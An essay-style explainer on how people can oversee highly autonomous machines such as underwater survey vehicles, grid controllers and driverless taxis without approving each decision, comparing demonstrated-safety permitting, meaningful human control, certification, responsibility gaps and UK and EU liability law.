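# Permitting highly autonomous systems once they are shown to be safe: human oversight without control of each decision

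## Human oversight and the case for permitting autonomy on evidence of safety

Human oversight of an AI system means that people direct the system, watch what it does and answer for the results. Often a person approves each decision, or follows the machine closely enough to step in. People can also decide beforehand what a machine may do, ask for evidence that it does this safely, let it run by itself, and withdraw permission if the results are bad. There is little choice but to use this second approach with some machines, such as autonomous underwater vehicles, which are uncrewed craft that survey the seabed or inspect pipelines.

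The pilot of an aerial drone can steer it by radio, but water absorbs radio waves so strongly that this generally fails below the surface. A cable carries signals well, but only as far as it reaches. Sound carries further but is slow. It travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so a message from a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to reach the ship, and the reply takes another ten. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, conclude that nobody can expect an operator to supervise or interrupt every decision of a machine without a reliable link to it. If the crew programs the vehicle to stop and wait for an answer at every choice, it will drift in a current for those twenty seconds, so waiting is sometimes a bad decision.

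Speed, like distance, can prevent a human from controlling each decision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of a power grid, where a controller has to balance loads within milliseconds to stop one failure from setting off the next. An engineer would be far too slow to do this, even with a perfect connection to the controller.

### Three forms of oversight

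In 2019 an expert group that the European Commission had set up published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. "Human agency and oversight" is one of the seven requirements in the guidelines, and the group named three ways to meet it. They differ in how much direct control a person has over individual decisions:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, a cycle being one pass from sensing to acting. An underwater vehicle on a cable, with a pilot watching its sonar, fits this description.
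- Human-on-the-loop: people take part in the design of the system and monitor its operation, and can step in. A ship's crew might receive a short acoustic status report every minute and be able to send an order to abort, which arrives late.
- Human-in-command: people decide whether, when and how to use the system, but not its individual decisions. The crew picks the survey area, loads the mission, and decides after recovery whether the vehicle dives again.

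Later writers have confusingly used the same labels for different things. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve human-in-command for the highest risks and use it to mean that people make the decisions while the AI system only advises. Their example is a loan officer who approves or overrides each recommendation from a credit model. Under the 2019 definitions, that officer is in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen use human-in-command to mean that people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the machine works within them, which is much closer to the 2019 sense. They add a fourth mode, human-out-of-the-loop, for systems like the grid controller that run without routine human involvement. But somebody still decided to install the controller and set its limits, so the 2019 scheme would probably count it as human-in-command. A rule that requires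 "human-in-command" is therefore ambiguous unless its drafters say which sense they intend. The 2019 sense is the useful one for autonomous machines, because it separates control over how a system is used from control over each decision it makes.

The expert group did not treat the three forms as equally safe in all conditions. It said that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more it needs "extensive testing and stricter governance". This is because a supervisor catches some of a machine's errors, and without one the developer has to make those errors rare or harmless before the machine is put into use.

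In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes much the same idea for software tools. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without that check, the tool has to qualify at a level that matches the risk. For example, when software looks for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts, an inspector who examines every image afresh can catch a crack that the software misses. An inspector who opens only the flagged images would not see that crack, and the part could be used in flight.

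The guidelines and EASA both require more evidence as human checking decreases, but neither specifies how much evidence is needed for a given degree of autonomy.

Kandikatla and Radeljić favour a competing rule, that human control should increase with the stakes. They would therefore require human confirmation, or outright human authority, for safety-critical manoeuvres in autonomous vehicles, such as collision avoidance. This seems wrong for collision avoidance, because a car that waits for someone to confirm an emergency stop will often hit the obstacle. The rule works much better for bank loans, where a day's delay does little damage. High stakes are a reason to want more assurance of some kind, but whether human oversight can provide it depends on how much time the person has and what they can see.

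### The conditional conclusion

Albrecht, Braun, Kosack and Krüger, writing at the German Aerospace Center, make a careful case for the alternative. They start from the reasons for building highly autonomous systems, which perform a whole task, including the response to failures, without moment-to-moment human supervision. Such systems promise speed and accuracy, and they keep people out of dangerous places. Involving a person in each decision gives up much of this benefit. The usual demand in AI ethics is for meaningful human control, which requires people to stay connected to a system's decisions closely enough to guide them and answer for them. Albrecht and colleagues hold that this demand is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy, so one of the two must be relaxed.

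Whether they would give up autonomy or human control depends on the use. They would give up autonomy where a person must answer for each grave decision, as with autonomous weapons. There they would allow at most a machine that advises a person or shares the work with one. Elsewhere they would give up control if the use raises no special ethical concern and someone has demonstrated a sufficient level of safety. Other forms of human oversight may then permit high autonomy. For self-driving cars and aircraft that meet these conditions, they find it "difficult to articulate what further ethical barrier" would remain.

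This claim is modest and easy to overstate. The paper is conceptual, presents no trials or accident records, and doesn't claim that any vehicle has met the conditions. It doesn't specify the other forms of oversight or the evidence that would suffice. It also gives no test for "special ethical concern". Weapons clearly raise such a concern and a cargo drone over open water probably doesn't, but many systems fall between these two cases.

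Human-in-command is the obvious candidate for the missing form of oversight, since Albrecht and colleagues call it the minimum that is potentially compatible with ethical use. But it does not ensure safety on its own. A manager who launches an untested vehicle on a whim still satisfies the definition, having decided when and how to use it. Safety has to come from a standard that the machine must meet, proof that it meets that standard, and limits on what happens afterwards.

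The remark about ethical barriers is also weaker evidence than it seems. An objection can exist even if it is hard to articulate, and the same paper describes a possible one. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because no one controlled or could foresee the machine's decision. Albrecht and colleagues believe that meaningful human control is the only answer to such gaps developed so far, so when they allow a driverless car without it, they leave the gap open. They must therefore hold that such a gap is tolerable where harms are rare enough and the use is ordinary enough. That may well be right, but it is a moral judgement that safety data can't settle.

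Sharma and Pursiainen raise a different concern, about unexpected events. AI systems cope with variation that resembles their training data, but the worst events in a power grid or water supply tend to be unlike anything in that data. A long record of normal operation is therefore poor evidence of how a system will behave when several things fail at once. Drawing on standards from the International Organization for Standardization, they conclude that higher autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. A submerged survey vehicle would not meet these conditions for most of its dive.

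Yet they also accept full automation for grid tasks that take milliseconds, provided that design and safeguards assure its safety. The two positions are consistent if "interrupt" means being able to switch the controller off rather than correct a particular action before it takes effect. On that reading, they disagree less with Albrecht and colleagues than it seems. Both pairs of conditions allow the system to make individual decisions without a person, and the open question is how quickly people must be able to stop the whole system. European law does not settle that question. Sharma and Pursiainen read the EU's AI Act of 2024 as not forbidding fully automated operation but requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

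### Levels of automation

Engineers use numbered levels to describe how much of a task a machine performs. For driving, SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines levels from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human drives, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system drives by itself within its operating limits (the "operational design domain", meaning certain roads, speeds and weather), and the driver must take over on request. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If something fails or the car leaves its operating limits, the system performs its own fallback, bringing the car to a safer state, for instance by pulling over. Level 5 is the same as level 4 but without the operating limits.

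A highly autonomous system in the sense above therefore begins at level 4. Albrecht and colleagues mention only level 5 when they apply their conclusion to cars, which makes their condition harder to meet than it needs to be. To demonstrate safety at level 5, a developer would need evidence for every road and every kind of weather. At level 4, where driverless taxis operate, a developer can gather evidence for one city and get permission to drive only there.

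The aviation scale sorts systems by how much authority they hold. EASA's 2023 concept paper on machine learning sets out three levels, each with two parts. Albrecht and colleagues match the three forms of oversight to these levels as follows.

| EASA level | What the system does | Matching oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (assistance) | 1A: augments what a person can do. 1B: helps the person choose a decision or action | Human-in-the-loop |
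| 2 (teaming) | 2A: helps the person reach his or her own goal, with a fixed division of tasks. 2B: works with the person towards a common goal, and the two can re-divide tasks in real time | Human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop |
| 3 (more autonomous machine) | 3A: decides and acts, and a person can override it. 3B: decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Human-on-the-loop or human-in-command |

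Level 3 is not divided any further, but the definitions more or less imply a division. Human-on-the-loop oversight includes the ability to intervene, and level 3B rules out overriding the system's decisions, so only human-in-command oversight is possible at 3B. The level numbers for aircraft systems don't match those for cars, since a level 3 car still needs a driver who can take over, which level 3B rules out for aircraft systems.

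EASA's 2023 guidance stopped at level 2. The agency has since added a level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without any link to decisions. In June, EASA (2026) released a new issue of the concept paper for comment, which also explores level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. According to an unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft describes two kinds of oversight for this level. In "remote" oversight, a person steps in only after an alert from the system. In "delegated" oversight, an independent system replaces the human monitor. If the summary is accurate, delegated oversight is an actual proposal for the kind of thing that Albrecht and colleagues left unnamed. It shifts part of the problem to the independent system, which would need its own evidence of safety.

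These levels describe how tasks are divided between the human and the system. They don't measure safety, and a level 4 car can drive less safely than the person it replaced.

### The parts of the approach

The demonstrated-safety approach, to give it a working name, is oversight that permits high autonomy after someone has shown the system to be safe, within limits and subject to withdrawal. Pieces of it are already routine for regulators. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask an applicant where the boundaries of intended operation lie, what nobody should use the system for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. Set out in order, the approach has seven parts:

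1. People choose which uses are suitable. Mapping the seabed is an easy candidate, and picking a target for a torpedo is not.
2. They set the required level of safety, usually against a benchmark such as the rate at which human operators cause the same harm.
3. The developer produces evidence from simulation, trials and operating records. There has to be enough exposure, counted in hours, miles, patients or actions, for rare harms to show up.
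4. The developer argues from that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles build on the same device.
5. The authority limits operation to the conditions that the evidence covers, and requires a fallback for everything outside them. A survey vehicle might have a maximum depth, and drop its ballast and surface if a sensor fails.
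6. The operator monitors the system in service and reports the safety data. With a submerged vehicle this mostly means reading the logs once it is back on deck.
7. The authority narrows or withdraws the permission if the results fall short of the required level, or if the developer has changed the system so much that the old evidence no longer applies.

An authority can withdraw permission for a fleet of underwater survey vehicles in an afternoon, but it may be unable to contact a vehicle already at depth until it surfaces. Until then, the only protection is the fallback its designers built in, so the evidence that the fallback works has to be stronger than for a machine that someone can stop at once.

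## How the approach differs from meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign group in London, introduced it in 2013, and by the following year it was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates at those talks, gave two premises for it:

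- People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all.
- A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

These premises exclude two extremes but leave a lot of room in between, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge. They use the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needs an agreed definition, and they expect where to draw the line to be a political choice. But they list what makes human control stronger. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about the purpose, the machine and the setting. A person should start the machine while that information is still relevant, something or someone should be able to intervene in time, and people should answer for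 the results.

Even for weapons, Roff and Moyes don't require a person to approve each decision of the machine. In their account, intervening "in time" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person. Article 36 has asked for control over "individual attacks", which is narrower, but a single attack can include many decisions that the machine makes by itself.

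The warning about the fire button also applies to the demonstrated-safety approach. An official who approves a fleet of driverless cars based on a safety case he doesn't understand is in much the same position as the soldier, because he has taken part in the decision without being able to judge it.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to supply the missing definition. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it could recognise and respond to strong reasons against the action, and if the process was the person's own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing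 fails the second. The two philosophers treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and they turn each test into a condition that the machine and the people behind it have to meet.

The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They explain "responds" with a device from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen if things were different. Let P be the claim that a cyclist is in the lane ahead. A car tracks P if both of these hold:

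- If P were true, the car would register a cyclist.
- If P were false, it would not.

The car must also do what the human reasons call for, such as slowing down and leaving room. Machine learning is probabilistic, so people have to choose a reasonable threshold for how reliably the car must do this. But the car has to respond this way across a wide range of situations, including ones that have not yet occurred.

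Their example of a failure is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies. It gets every new picture right, but only because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that recognises cyclists mostly by the rider's upright shape may have an excellent record in a city where nobody rides a recumbent bicycle. A regulator who looked only at the injury rate would approve the car, although it does not track cyclists. The demonstrated-safety approach is open to this mistake whenever its only evidence is a count of harms, which is one reason to want a safety case that also explains why the harms are rare.

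The relevant reasons can be those of a designer or a legislator as well as those of the person using the machine. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions between road users, but not an individual driver's private interpretation of them. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes tracking as the foundation for guidelines on routine driving in which the right action is unclear. If a car can give a cyclist more room only by crossing a solid line, the traffic rule and the cyclist's safety are both relevant reasons, and the tracking condition does not settle which should take priority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. People can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the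 norms the system should follow.

The condition also allows engineers to change the road instead of the car. A vehicle that can't interact safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if cyclists have a separate lane. In practice, this is the same as an operating limit.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system be in a position to understand (a) what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash. He is still to blame, because his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew that he would drive. Similarly, the person responsible for harm caused by a machine may have acted long before the harm occurred.

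The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody does. The programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide wisely. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have had too little training with it. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intended any misuse.

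Meaningful human control of this kind doesn't guarantee good conduct. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war, she controls the weapon and is guilty. Conversely, a machine may have an excellent safety record but be outside human control, because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. A regulator therefore can't infer either safety or control from proof of the other.

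### Whether high autonomy rules out control

Albrecht and colleagues call meaningful human control incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, and they believe that a person can be genuinely responsible for a machine's decision only by being close to it. An operator therefore has to take part in every ethically weighty decision and have enough expertise to evaluate it. At the highest levels of autonomy, the system makes those decisions without an operator.

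The conclusion follows from these premises, but it depends mainly on the premise about closeness, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject. On their account, a person can be in control without being near the outcome in space or time. They partly agree with Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon without anyone supervising the attack if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. But they object that existing procedures do not ensure that commanders understand what the machine can do. Commanders would have to judge, among other things, how accurate it is, how enemies might tamper with it, and whether staff could deactivate it at once, and requiring them to make these judgments does not ensure that they can.

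They also give an example from civil aviation. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the collision-avoidance system, although they can override it. Much of their responsibility is therefore to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, or to have others check. Designers have a duty to make these checks possible.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) develops this reading for autonomous systems in general. He describes the concept as control that people can exert "even when they are not in operational control". He sorts people by their distance from the machine. Users are "proximal", and remote supervisors are on the boundary. Designers, regulators and society at large are "distal", and exert control by changing the design, the rules or the training, both before and during operation.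 To apply the framework, an engineer identifies these people, traces the chain of control from each of them to the machine, and asks whether they have the knowledge and ability to act. For a level 4 taxi, the chain would include people such as designers and regulators, but no driver.

Calvert based this framework on a literature review, not trials, and he concedes that it captures tracking less well than tracing. The definition is broad enough to count legislators and society as controllers, so people must apply the tracing condition strictly. Otherwise, almost any lawful machine would seem to be under meaningful human control. Tracing requires an identifiable person with both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so "society" cannot satisfy it.

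Liu and Xu keep closer to the strict reading. They want people to make the final decision in high-risk operations, such as those of surgical robots and autonomous weapons, with the AI system serving only as support. Yet their chapter also describes meaningful human control as preserving responsibility without direct and constant operational control, which is the Delft reading. They report that no definition is universally accepted.

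The incompatibility therefore exists under only one of the two definitions. Albrecht and colleagues showed only that driverless cars are beyond an operator's control, which is close to being true by definition. It would be a mistake to cite them as having shown that such cars are beyond human control.

The Delft account is hard to apply in practice to vehicles without a driver. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), on partially automated driving, uses the idea of a "moral operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which a system can track the reasons that people have set. Outside those conditions, the system should hand control and responsibility over to people, which is feasible when a driver is in the seat. A driverless taxi has nobody who can take over in time, so it has to perform its fallback, and responsibility has to stay with the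 people who designed and approved that fallback.

### Certification and oversight

Cummings (2019), a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the magazine *Technology and Society*, that "meaningful human certification" should be required instead of meaningful human control. The essay draws on two disasters in which people were fully in control. In 1994, American fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the event. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners using faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates. The pilots in Iraq had too little time and information to decide well. In Belgrade,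 the crucial decision was to approve the target, long before the aircraft took off.

She concludes that people exert the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. She proposes that a senior person certify the target, and that the manufacturer and the military prove that the weapon can identify and engage such targets significantly better than people could in similar circumstances. She thinks there would be an obligation to use autonomous targeting if it ever met this standard. She would also abolish the indemnity that protects American weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

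This is close to the demonstrated-safety approach, which Cummings acknowledges is incomplete. In her view in 2019, engineers did not know how to test machine-learned systems for errors in unforeseen conditions, and nobody had worked out how to certify either military or civilian systems.

Calvert replies that certification is already part of meaningful human control, since the certifier is one of the people to whom a system's behaviour can be traced. He suggests that Cummings was criticising an older version of the concept. That is fair, but the two approaches still differ. Cummings would accept proof that the machine outperforms people, while the tracing condition also requires someone who understands the machine's capabilities and likely effects. A certifier doesn't gain that understanding from test results.

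Some confusion comes from using "control" for everything people do about a machine. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or during use. Oversight happens at the level of management and policy, or after the event. Restricting a driverless taxi's speed and giving a remote operator a stop button are control. Auditing its logs, investigating its crashes and making its owner pay for them are oversight. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) makes a related distinction between direct control, such as whether an operator can override the machine, and indirect control, which is how far people can trust its performance.

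The demonstrated-safety approach gives up human control during each decision but keeps oversight. Manheim and Homewood add, however, that oversight can prevent harm only through control. An auditor's finding that a taxi fails to detect cyclists after dark protects nobody until someone changes the software or stops the taxis from running at night. The approach therefore still needs control, in the form of limits that people build in beforehand and can tighten later.

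Manheim and Homewood are sceptical about how far such limits can go. Designers can define every relevant scenario in advance for a fuel injection pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Where designers can't do this, Manheim and Homewood think some ongoing human oversight is necessary. Designers clearly can't do it for city streets, so this position counts against a taxi that nobody is monitoring. A defender of the taxi could reply that nobody defines every scenario for human drivers either, and that what matters is how often the undefined ones lead to harm. That reply works only if people can measure such harms before too many occur.

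Their paper also warns that a change of use can undermine human oversight. A scheme may rely on someone in the car to take over if rain blocks the sensors, which won't work when the passengers are children. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions needs someone to notice that it has stopped, but during a delivery there may be nobody inside. The evidence for the old use doesn't apply to the new one, so the operator has to examine the oversight again.

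When nothing better is available, they suggest a rough measure of how well supervision works. It multiplies the share of operation supervised by the share of failures detected there and the share of those that somebody fixes. If a taxi company reviews the logs of 90% of its trips, finds half of the near misses in them, and corrects 80% of what it finds, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Almost two thirds of the near misses would go uncorrected, although each of the three figures might look acceptable in a report.

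### A driverless taxi injures a cyclist

Suppose a level 4 taxi pulls out at dusk to pass a parked van. It hits a cyclist towing a trailer and breaks her leg. The system had sensed the bicycle and the trailer but classified them as stationary objects at the roadside. Nobody was watching the car. The approaches differ on who should have made which decisions.

| Approach | Who decides | When | On what information | What counts as failure | Who answers |
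|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in each weighty decision, as Albrecht and colleagues read meaningful human control | A remote operator | As the taxi pulls out | Live video and sensor data | The taxi moves without approval, or the operator approves without being able to judge | The operator |
| Tracking and tracing | Designers, the taxi company and the traffic authority | Before the trip, and in later updates | What the system responds to, and its known limits | The taxi does not respond to the cyclist as it should, or no one person understands the system and accepts responsibility | Someone who meets both parts of the tracing condition, such as a head of safety |
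| Meaningful human certification, transferred from weapons to taxis | The manufacturer and a certifying authority | Before service | Tests against human drivers in similar conditions | The system is not significantly better than people | The manufacturer, and whoever certified the taxi |
| Demonstrated safety | The authority that grants permission and the company that deploys the taxi | Before service, and again as results come in | The safety case and the operating record | Harm exceeds the benchmark, or the taxi runs outside its operating limits | Whoever the law makes liable |

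The remote operator would probably not have helped. According to Cummings, even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to act after seeing a problem. At 30 kilometres an hour, the taxi travels more than four metres in that time, and any delay in the video link would add to that distance. If the operator had to approve each manoeuvre, either the taxi would be too slow for traffic or the operator would end up approving everything. In effect, the strict reading prohibits the taxi rather than making it safer, though prohibition may be right for some machines.

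How the other approaches judge the collision depends on what people knew beforehand.

If the company knew that trailers confused the system and launched it anyway, tracing clearly identifies a culpable person. The demonstrated-safety approach might do worse here. The fleet could still injure fewer cyclists per kilometre than human drivers do, and so meet its benchmark even though someone was plainly to blame. A benchmark based only on an overall rate can hide a known fault that the company could have fixed. An authority should therefore require companies to disclose and deal with such faults even when the overall rate is good.

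If the engineers knew about the fault but the executives who signed the safety case did not, the taxi raises the same problem as the weapon whose programmers and commanders each lack part of what responsibility requires. To prevent this, the organisation has to make sure that the engineers' knowledge reaches the person who accepts responsibility before that person signs.

The hardest case is an unknown fault that reasonable testing would not have revealed. The taxi failed to track the cyclist. Whether it also fails the tracing condition depends on how detailed a person's understanding has to be, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open. If a person need only understand in general that the system has undiscovered faults, that some will hurt people, and that the company will answer for them, then the company can satisfy the condition by having a competent person accept that risk. If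 the person must understand the particular weakness, hardly any complex machine will satisfy it. The general requirement seems more reasonable, since nobody expects the head of an airline to foresee each mechanical failure. But it is also much easier to meet, and critics may suspect that accepting responsibility for everything unknown commits a person to very little.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn make it harder to hold people responsible for what the machines do. We normally hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they can control it or predict what it will do, and they become less able to do either as it learns from its own experience. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, we might blame the programmer,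 the commander or the machine. But the programmer may have given fair warning about the weapon's limits, the commander did not choose the particular target, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

An injury without a culprit is a gap of this kind only when we would have blamed a human driver for it. If a cyclist slips on ice and falls under the wheels of a careful driver, we call it an accident and don't look for anyone to blame. A driver who saw a woman on a bicycle and drove on as if she were a roadside object would be careless, but when a machine does the same thing, nobody seems to have been careless.

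Albrecht and colleagues recognise only one answer, which is an operator who takes part in the decision. But by their own account, an operator who approves decisions without being able to assess them is not meaningfully responsible for the harm. So putting an operator in the loop does not close the gap either when decisions are as fast as the taxi's. It may even be worse than leaving the gap open, since people could blame someone who never had a chance to prevent the collision. Tracing does better when somebody knew of the fault or should have known.

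Philosophers disagree about how much of a problem is left. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think we need not be so concerned about them, and those who are concerned. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap. One argument for this view is that designers, testers, managers and regulators all contributed to the taxi's behaviour, so there may be too many responsible people rather than too few. This is persuasive if "responsible" means owing the cyclist an explanation and some help, but less so if it means being to blame. When a fault was unforeseeable, every contributor may have acted well, and then none of them is to blame, however many there were.

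Königs takes the second of Friedman's positions. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, he challenges the alarm over these gaps and holds that we need not be too concerned about them even where they occur. The case for this view is fairly strong in traffic. Imagine that human-driven taxis injure 100 cyclists a year in some city, that driverless ones would injure 40, and that in 10 of those 40 cases nobody would be to blame. Refusing the driverless taxis because of those 10 cases would mean 60 more injuries a year, which few cyclists would accept in order to have someone to blame.

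There are two replies to this argument. The first is that people who expect no blame may take less care, which would push the number of injuries above 40. The law can influence that incentive. The second is that victims are owed a responsible person, however many or few injuries there are. Sparrow's argument is of this second kind, and it is stronger for machines meant to kill than for self-driving cars.

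Danaher goes further than Königs. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, because some choices are tragic and a machine can relieve people of the burden of making them. This may be right for an emergency in which every option harms someone, but it doesn't apply to the taxi, which made a perception error and faced no such dilemma.

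Part of the disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the gap is four separate problems, which concern culpability (blame for a wrong), moral accountability (the duty to explain one's conduct to others), public accountability (the corresponding duty of officials and institutions towards citizens) and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also calls the single concept defective and would replace it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The fourfold division is more useful for judging what the law can do.

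### Liability without control

Legislators can decide who pays for a harm without deciding who is morally to blame, so they don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. Britain has largely taken this approach, according to a law firm's overview published on Mondaq in early 2026. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, its insurer pays first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

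The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an immunity for the "user-in-charge", the person who sits in a car that drives itself for part of a journey and may have to take over. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, this person is not responsible for how the car drives. If the car hits a cyclist while the user is reading email, the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for the driving. The immunity ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It doesn't cover offences unrelated to driving, or tampering with the system. Many provisions of the Act were not yet in force when the overview appeared.

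A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, and its passenger does not need the immunity because they were never the driver. If the taxi injures a cyclist, the insurer pays the cyclist and the authorised entity is responsible for how the taxi drove. Neither obligation requires anyone to have been in control at the moment of the collision.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances they may presume the defect or the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the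 safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court might well find that a driverless taxi is defective if it fails to detect a cyclist with a trailer, even if the fleet as a whole is safer than human drivers. A company may therefore have to pay damages even if its system meets a safety benchmark.

This kind of payment helps the cyclist, but it does not make anyone culpable. The insurer who pays for her treatment has done nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only a causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If legislators tried to close the gap by convicting someone who lacked these, the conviction would be unfair and hard for prosecutors to obtain.

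The law does better with accountability. Under the British Act, authorised entities and licensed operators can be required to share information, and each can be required to nominate an individual responsible for it. Giving false or misleading safety information is an offence, and the nominated individual is deemed to have committed an equivalent one, subject to a defence of due diligence. The individual is therefore personally responsible for the honesty of the safety evidence, not for a collision. This resembles the part of the tracing condition about knowing that others may blame you, but it falls short of the part about understanding the system, because a person can pass on accurate data without understanding what the data mean.

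Liability can also encourage active responsibility, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Manheim and Homewood class liability as remedial oversight, which works through incentives and cannot undo a death. They also see a strong argument against undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements, because other companies learn nothing from them. A scheme in which the insurer pays first has the same weakness if everyone loses interest once the cyclist is paid, so it also needs the reporting duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would add training and education for the people who design and operate the machines, because new liability rules don't give anyone the understanding that tracing requires.

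A company could go beyond the law and have a named person who meets both parts of the tracing condition sign its safety case. If a fault was known or foreseeable, that person could fairly take the blame, and critics would have the moral responsibility they ask for. If nobody could have foreseen the fault, the signatory could still explain what happened, apologise and have the fleet repaired. In that case it is doubtful that anyone wronged the cyclist, and blaming the signatory anyway would be unjust, although this will not satisfy people who insist that she is owed someone to blame.

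## Which uses can do without human control of each decision

Albrecht and colleagues would relax human control only for uses that are less ethically demanding than weapons, so their proposal depends on what "less ethically demanding" means. It cannot mean that less is at stake, because they are willing to consider autonomous aircraft, and a fault in an airliner's flight controls could kill 300 people. Many people would also say that a benefits office that wrongly refuses a £60 claim owes the claimant an answer from a human being, even though the mistake kills nobody. Nor can the phrase mean that the task involves no moral judgement, because drivers make small moral judgements all the time, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

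It is more useful to sort uses by why people object to them. Permitting a system once it is shown to be safe suits uses where the only serious objection is that the machine might do the job badly, since proof that it does the job well answers that objection. This approach is at best incomplete for uses that people would object to however well the machine performed.

### A test for suitable uses

Five questions help to tell which uses are suitable:

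- Intent: do people use the system in order to harm someone?
- Judgement: does the system decide what a person is entitled to or deserves?
- Reversal: can the people affected contest the result and undo it in time?
- Consent: did the people exposed to the risk accept it?
- Perfect performance: would a serious objection remain if the system never made a mistake?

| Use | Intent | Judgement | Reversal | Consent | Objection despite perfect performance |
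|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater survey | No | No | Mostly, since the usual damage is to equipment | Yes, by the crew and the owner | None |
| Driverless taxi | No | No | Not for deaths and serious injuries | Passengers yes, bystanders no | Little that concerns control of each decision |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | No | No | Only if someone notices the mistake in time | Only if the hospital asks | Minor |
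| Refusing a benefit claim | No, though the refusal is deliberate | Yes | Yes, by appeal, but the money comes late | No | Yes, where the rules leave room for discretion |
| Choosing a human target | Yes | In effect, yes | No | No | Yes, on the dignity argument |

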